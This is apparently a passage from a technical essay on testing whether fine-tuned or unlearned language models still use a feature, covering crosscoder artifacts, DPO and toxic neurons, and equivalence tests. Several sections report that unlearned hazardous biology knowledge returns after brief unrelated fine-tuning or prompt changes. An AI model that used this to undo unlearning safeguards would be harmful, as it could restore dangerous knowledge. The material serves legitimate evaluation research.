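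A change in the inputs can look like a change in the network. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on base models, which only continue text, and applied them to chat models, which are fine-tuned for conversation. The share of the activations' variance that the autoencoders failed to reproduce rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed too. Someone who compared a base model on web pages with a chat model on chats would wrongly attribute the whole increase to fine-tuning.

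The same intervention can also have a different size in each checkpoint. Suppose the background coordinate is $h$, and fine-tuning makes it four times larger while dividing its weight by four:

$$\text{before: } h = g,\ \ s = b + 2h, \qquad\qquad \text{after: } h = 4g,\ \ s = b + \tfrac12 h.$$

Every photograph's score is unchanged, but the gradient along $h$ has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and so has the effect of adding 1 to $h$. To avoid mistaking this for reduced use of the feature, the auditor can patch in each checkpoint's own activation for the opposite background, which changes the score by 4 in both. The size of an intervention can also determine the result within a single checkpoint. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that setting features to zero did little to remove knowledge, and that removing it required setting them to negative values.

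### Finding the same feature again

The simplest way to find a feature in the fine-tuned model is to reuse the direction that represented it before fine-tuning. This fails if the encoder now represents the feature in a different direction, as happened under some of the penalties applied during training. A newly fitted probe can find the new direction, but it may find something else that correlates with the feature. Refitting a whole dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder is riskier, because two sparse autoencoders can work equally well and contain different features, a problem that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines.

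Even if the old direction still works, the feature may be active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues looked at words for which the base and chat models' activations differed substantially. The base model's dictionary still captured much of what was distinctive about the chat model's activations, but only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. The overlap is low partly because they chose words on which the models differed, but their experiment on refusals supports the conclusion. Of the 64 base-dictionary features that best distinguished harmful requests in the chat model, only five were among the top 64 in the base model. An auditor who tested only one set of prompts could mistake such a shift for the loss of a feature.

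A **crosscoder** learns one dictionary for both checkpoints at once. Each entry, called a latent, has a single activation $f_j(x)$ for a given text but a separate direction in each checkpoint. Leaving out constant terms,

$$h^{\text{before}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{before}}, \qquad h^{\text{after}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{after}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{after}}$ has a length near zero, the fine-tuned model seems to have lost the feature.

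Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference is often wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its descriptions simple with an L1 penalty, which charges each latent

$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert\right).$$

The penalty can therefore shrink a weak direction to zero. In a simplified version with a squared error, a feature of strength $c$ gets a direction of length $\max(0, c - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\mu = 0.5$, if a feature's strength falls from 2 to 0.4, its direction's length falls from 1.5 to 0, so the feature appears to be gone even though it has kept a fifth of its strength.

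The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a surviving feature in two. Suppose the feature has activation 3 and the same direction, of length 1, in both checkpoints. The penalty for one shared latent is $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. Two latents, each with a direction in only one checkpoint, have a total penalty of $3 \times (1+0) + 3 \times (0+1) = 6$ and reproduce the activations equally well. If training produces the split version, one latent looks like a feature that fine-tuning removed, and the other like a feature that fine-tuning created.

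Minder and colleagues mainly studied features that fine-tuning appeared to create. They measured how well latents that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, suitably rescaled, explained the base model's activations. By this test, 2,132 of 3,176 were present in both models. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. Splitting a feature into a separate latent for each model uses more of that limit than sharing one latent. This crosscoder had 134 seemingly exclusive latents, of which only one was present in both models by the same test. Splitting can also make a shared feature look exclusive to the base model, so apparent losses deserve the same suspicion, although Minder and colleagues left them largely unexplored.

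In 109 pairs, a latent exclusive to the base model had nearly the same direction as one exclusive to the chat model. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so some of the pairs reflect a real change in when the feature is active.

BatchTopK can make the opposite error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found that it favours features common to both checkpoints and misses small changes from narrow fine-tuning, even when these changes strongly affect behaviour. To correct this, they reserve most of the dictionary for differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) similarly sets aside latents for each model.

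No dictionary captures everything in a model's activations. Minder and colleagues found that adding all the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses. Adding instead the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reproduce closed slightly more. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that, with sparse autoencoders, no test on the dictionary's features can detect what is in that remainder. A missing latent is therefore a reason to test the network's outputs, but is not in itself evidence that the network has stopped using the feature.

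### Changed behaviour, surviving parts

Fine-tuning can change what a model does while leaving most of the relevant weights almost as they were. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made GPT-2 medium less toxic using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

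Each neuron in an MLP has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. Lee and colleagues identified 128 value vectors that promote toxic words. DPO barely changed these vectors, but small changes across earlier layers moved the residual stream away from the regions that activate their neurons. When they made the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times larger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

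This shows that the fine-tuned model could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by reducing those neurons' activations. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested that explanation in four language models. Setting the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which moved towards toxicity and half away from it. Patching only the neurons that moved away matched or came close to DPO's full effect, and in two models exceeded it, as one might expect when the patch leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity. Both studies found the value vectors almost unchanged, so they agree that the toxic vectors survive but disagree about how DPO works.

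Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked a similar question about unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge. They trained two language models to lose well-known concepts, then restored parts of the original models, five layers at a time. Their recovery score is 0 if the restoration does nothing and 1 if the model's word scores match the original's. Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the neurons' activations and the attention outputs together gave a top score above 0.9.

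Together, the two results are good evidence that the value vectors still work, since the second restoration succeeded with the unlearned model's own vectors. They are weaker evidence that the unlearned model still stores the answers, because the restored activations came from the original model as it processed the same question and may already have contained the answer. Restoring activations in only the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more, which is consistent with this possibility.

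A control in an experiment on image classifiers shows how serious the problem can be. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, matched features between original and unlearned classifiers, then pushed each unlearned value towards the original one:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}}).$$

If the original value is 2 and the unlearned value is 0.5, the result is 15.5, far above any value in the original model. Most of the 12 methods Jang and colleagues tested failed to keep the forgotten class from returning. Fine-tuning the pretrained model again without that class also failed, as its accuracy on birds went from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues reasonably suggest that the features came from pretraining. Such a large change might also produce the answer "bird" in a network that doesn't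 normally use those features.

### Disuse for one task and not another

A model can also stop using a feature for one task but keep a related ability. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in the language model Gemma 3 stopped it from producing French but didn't reduce its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This fits an earlier result in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), where changing one feature switched the language of a model's output in up to 90% of cases while largely preserving the meaning.

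A claim that a model has stopped using a feature has to name the task as well as the feature. The suppressed model fails to write in French when asked, but it still translates from French normally. The feature the researchers suppressed seems to matter for choosing the output language, while comprehension seems to rely on something else. An auditor who tested only writing might wrongly conclude that the model no longer used any information about French.

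### Relearning as a test

Another way to look for surviving knowledge is to train the model a little more and see how quickly the knowledge returns. However, training data that contain the forgotten facts may simply teach them again. *BLUR* (2025) found that recovery was greater when the new data overlapped more with the forgotten data. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an attack in which training on some of the forgotten facts restored little beyond those facts, which looks more like teaching than recovery.

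Training on unrelated data avoids this problem. In a 2026 experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, training on school mathematics raised one version's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 28.1% to 69.5%. The original model scored 73.2%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model biology, and its general knowledge score fell slightly, so a general improvement doesn't explain the result. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), however, training on irrelevant examples did not restore the knowledge, but training on a few relevant ones did.

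Relearning can also repair a model that unlearning has broken. Another version in the same experiment improved from 26.4% to 54.1% on biology, but its general score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case, in which general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery even when general ability is stable. The 2026 experiment also restored correct answers by removing a direction from the activations. When the models explained these newly correct answers, the explanation supported the answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. Even for questions they had answered correctly all along, it did so in only 60% to 63% of cases, so some of the mismatch came from the unlearning itself. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

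The best comparison for an unlearned model is a model that never learned the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that a model retrained without them resisted relearning better than the unlearned models did. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators regained forgotten digits less than a retrained one did, but regained a forgotten facial attribute more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that the models should start from the same accuracy and be tested on facts held out of the relearning data.

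### Still used, or only available?

Fast relearning may seem to show that the model was using the knowledge all along. If a little unrelated training restores the knowledge, nearly all the parts that store and retrieve it must have still been in place. On the role account, one could say that those parts still had their roles but something was blocking them. The blocking might even depend on the feature, since a model that answers badly only on biology questions has to distinguish them from other questions.

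The argument on the other side is that relearning changes the weights, so it tests a different network. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, make this objection. A small example shows its force. Let the score be $s = b + w\,a\,g$, where $a$ is how strongly a fixed encoder represents the background and $w$ is the weight that the last layer gives it. At first $w = 0$, so changing the background has no effect, whatever $a$ is. Now train the last layer on data in which the background would help, with $\mathbb{E}(\delta g) = -c$ for the error $\delta$. One step of size $\eta$ raises $w$ to $\eta a c$, so the background's total weight in the score becomes

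$$w\,a = \eta\,a^2 c.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, this is 0.2 if $a = 1$ and 0.002 if $a = 0.1$. Neither network relied on the background before the step, but the first relearns it a hundred times faster, so the speed of relearning here measures how available the feature was.

The second argument is stronger if "use" means affecting the output. To show that the unlearned model itself still uses the knowledge, researchers have to recover it without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the lost answers by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to focus on certain keywords. Their method tries several sets of keywords for each question, so some successes may be lucky guesses, but the rest show that the knowledge still affects the output on some inputs.

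A feature's availability can matter more than its use. If anyone can download a model and train it further, hazardous knowledge that returns after a few training steps is a danger even if the released version never uses it. For a résumé screener that nobody will retrain, the current effect of the applicant's sex on its output matters more.

### How to state a negative result

Auditors often report that a feature's remaining effect was "not significantly different from zero", which is weak evidence of disuse because a small or noisy test can miss a large effect. A better report gives a confidence interval for the remaining effect and compares it with a tolerance, the largest effect the auditor is willing to ignore. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. In the 2026 unlearning experiment, for example, removing the direction responsible for refusals from one model recovered no biology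 knowledge, and the 95% confidence interval excluded improvements of more than 1.4 percentage points.

In an invented example, an auditor puts the same birds on water and land backgrounds and measures how much the swap changes the log odds of "waterbird". Before fine-tuning, the average change was 2.0. The auditor decides in advance to tolerate an average change of up to 0.15 in either direction, then runs two audits on the same fine-tuned checkpoint and a third after training it further.

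| | 100 birds | 1,600 birds | 400 birds, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.10 to 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interval within ±0.15? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Birds whose log odds change by more than 0.5 | 53 | 850 | 0 |

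The first audit is the only one without a significant effect, but it gives the weakest evidence of disuse, since the true average could be as high as 0.22. The second audit's interval excludes zero, but it is narrow enough to fall within the tolerance.

The second audit still doesn't support a claim of disuse. The average is small because the background raises some birds' scores and lowers others', and more than half of the birds change by over 0.5. The auditor therefore needs a second tolerance, for individual birds. Suppose it allows at most 1% of birds to change by more than 0.5. In the third audit none of the 400 did, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

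$$1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.75\%,$$

and the checkpoint passes both tests. With no such changes among only 100 birds, the bound would have been about 3%, and the result would have been inconclusive.

This test changes the input, so an added copy of the feature can't hide the model's reliance on it, as it could if the auditor ablated one component. The result applies only to birds and backgrounds like those in the test. The auditor also needs to justify the tolerances. For a résumé screener, a natural choice is the smallest change in score that could move an applicant across the interview threshold.
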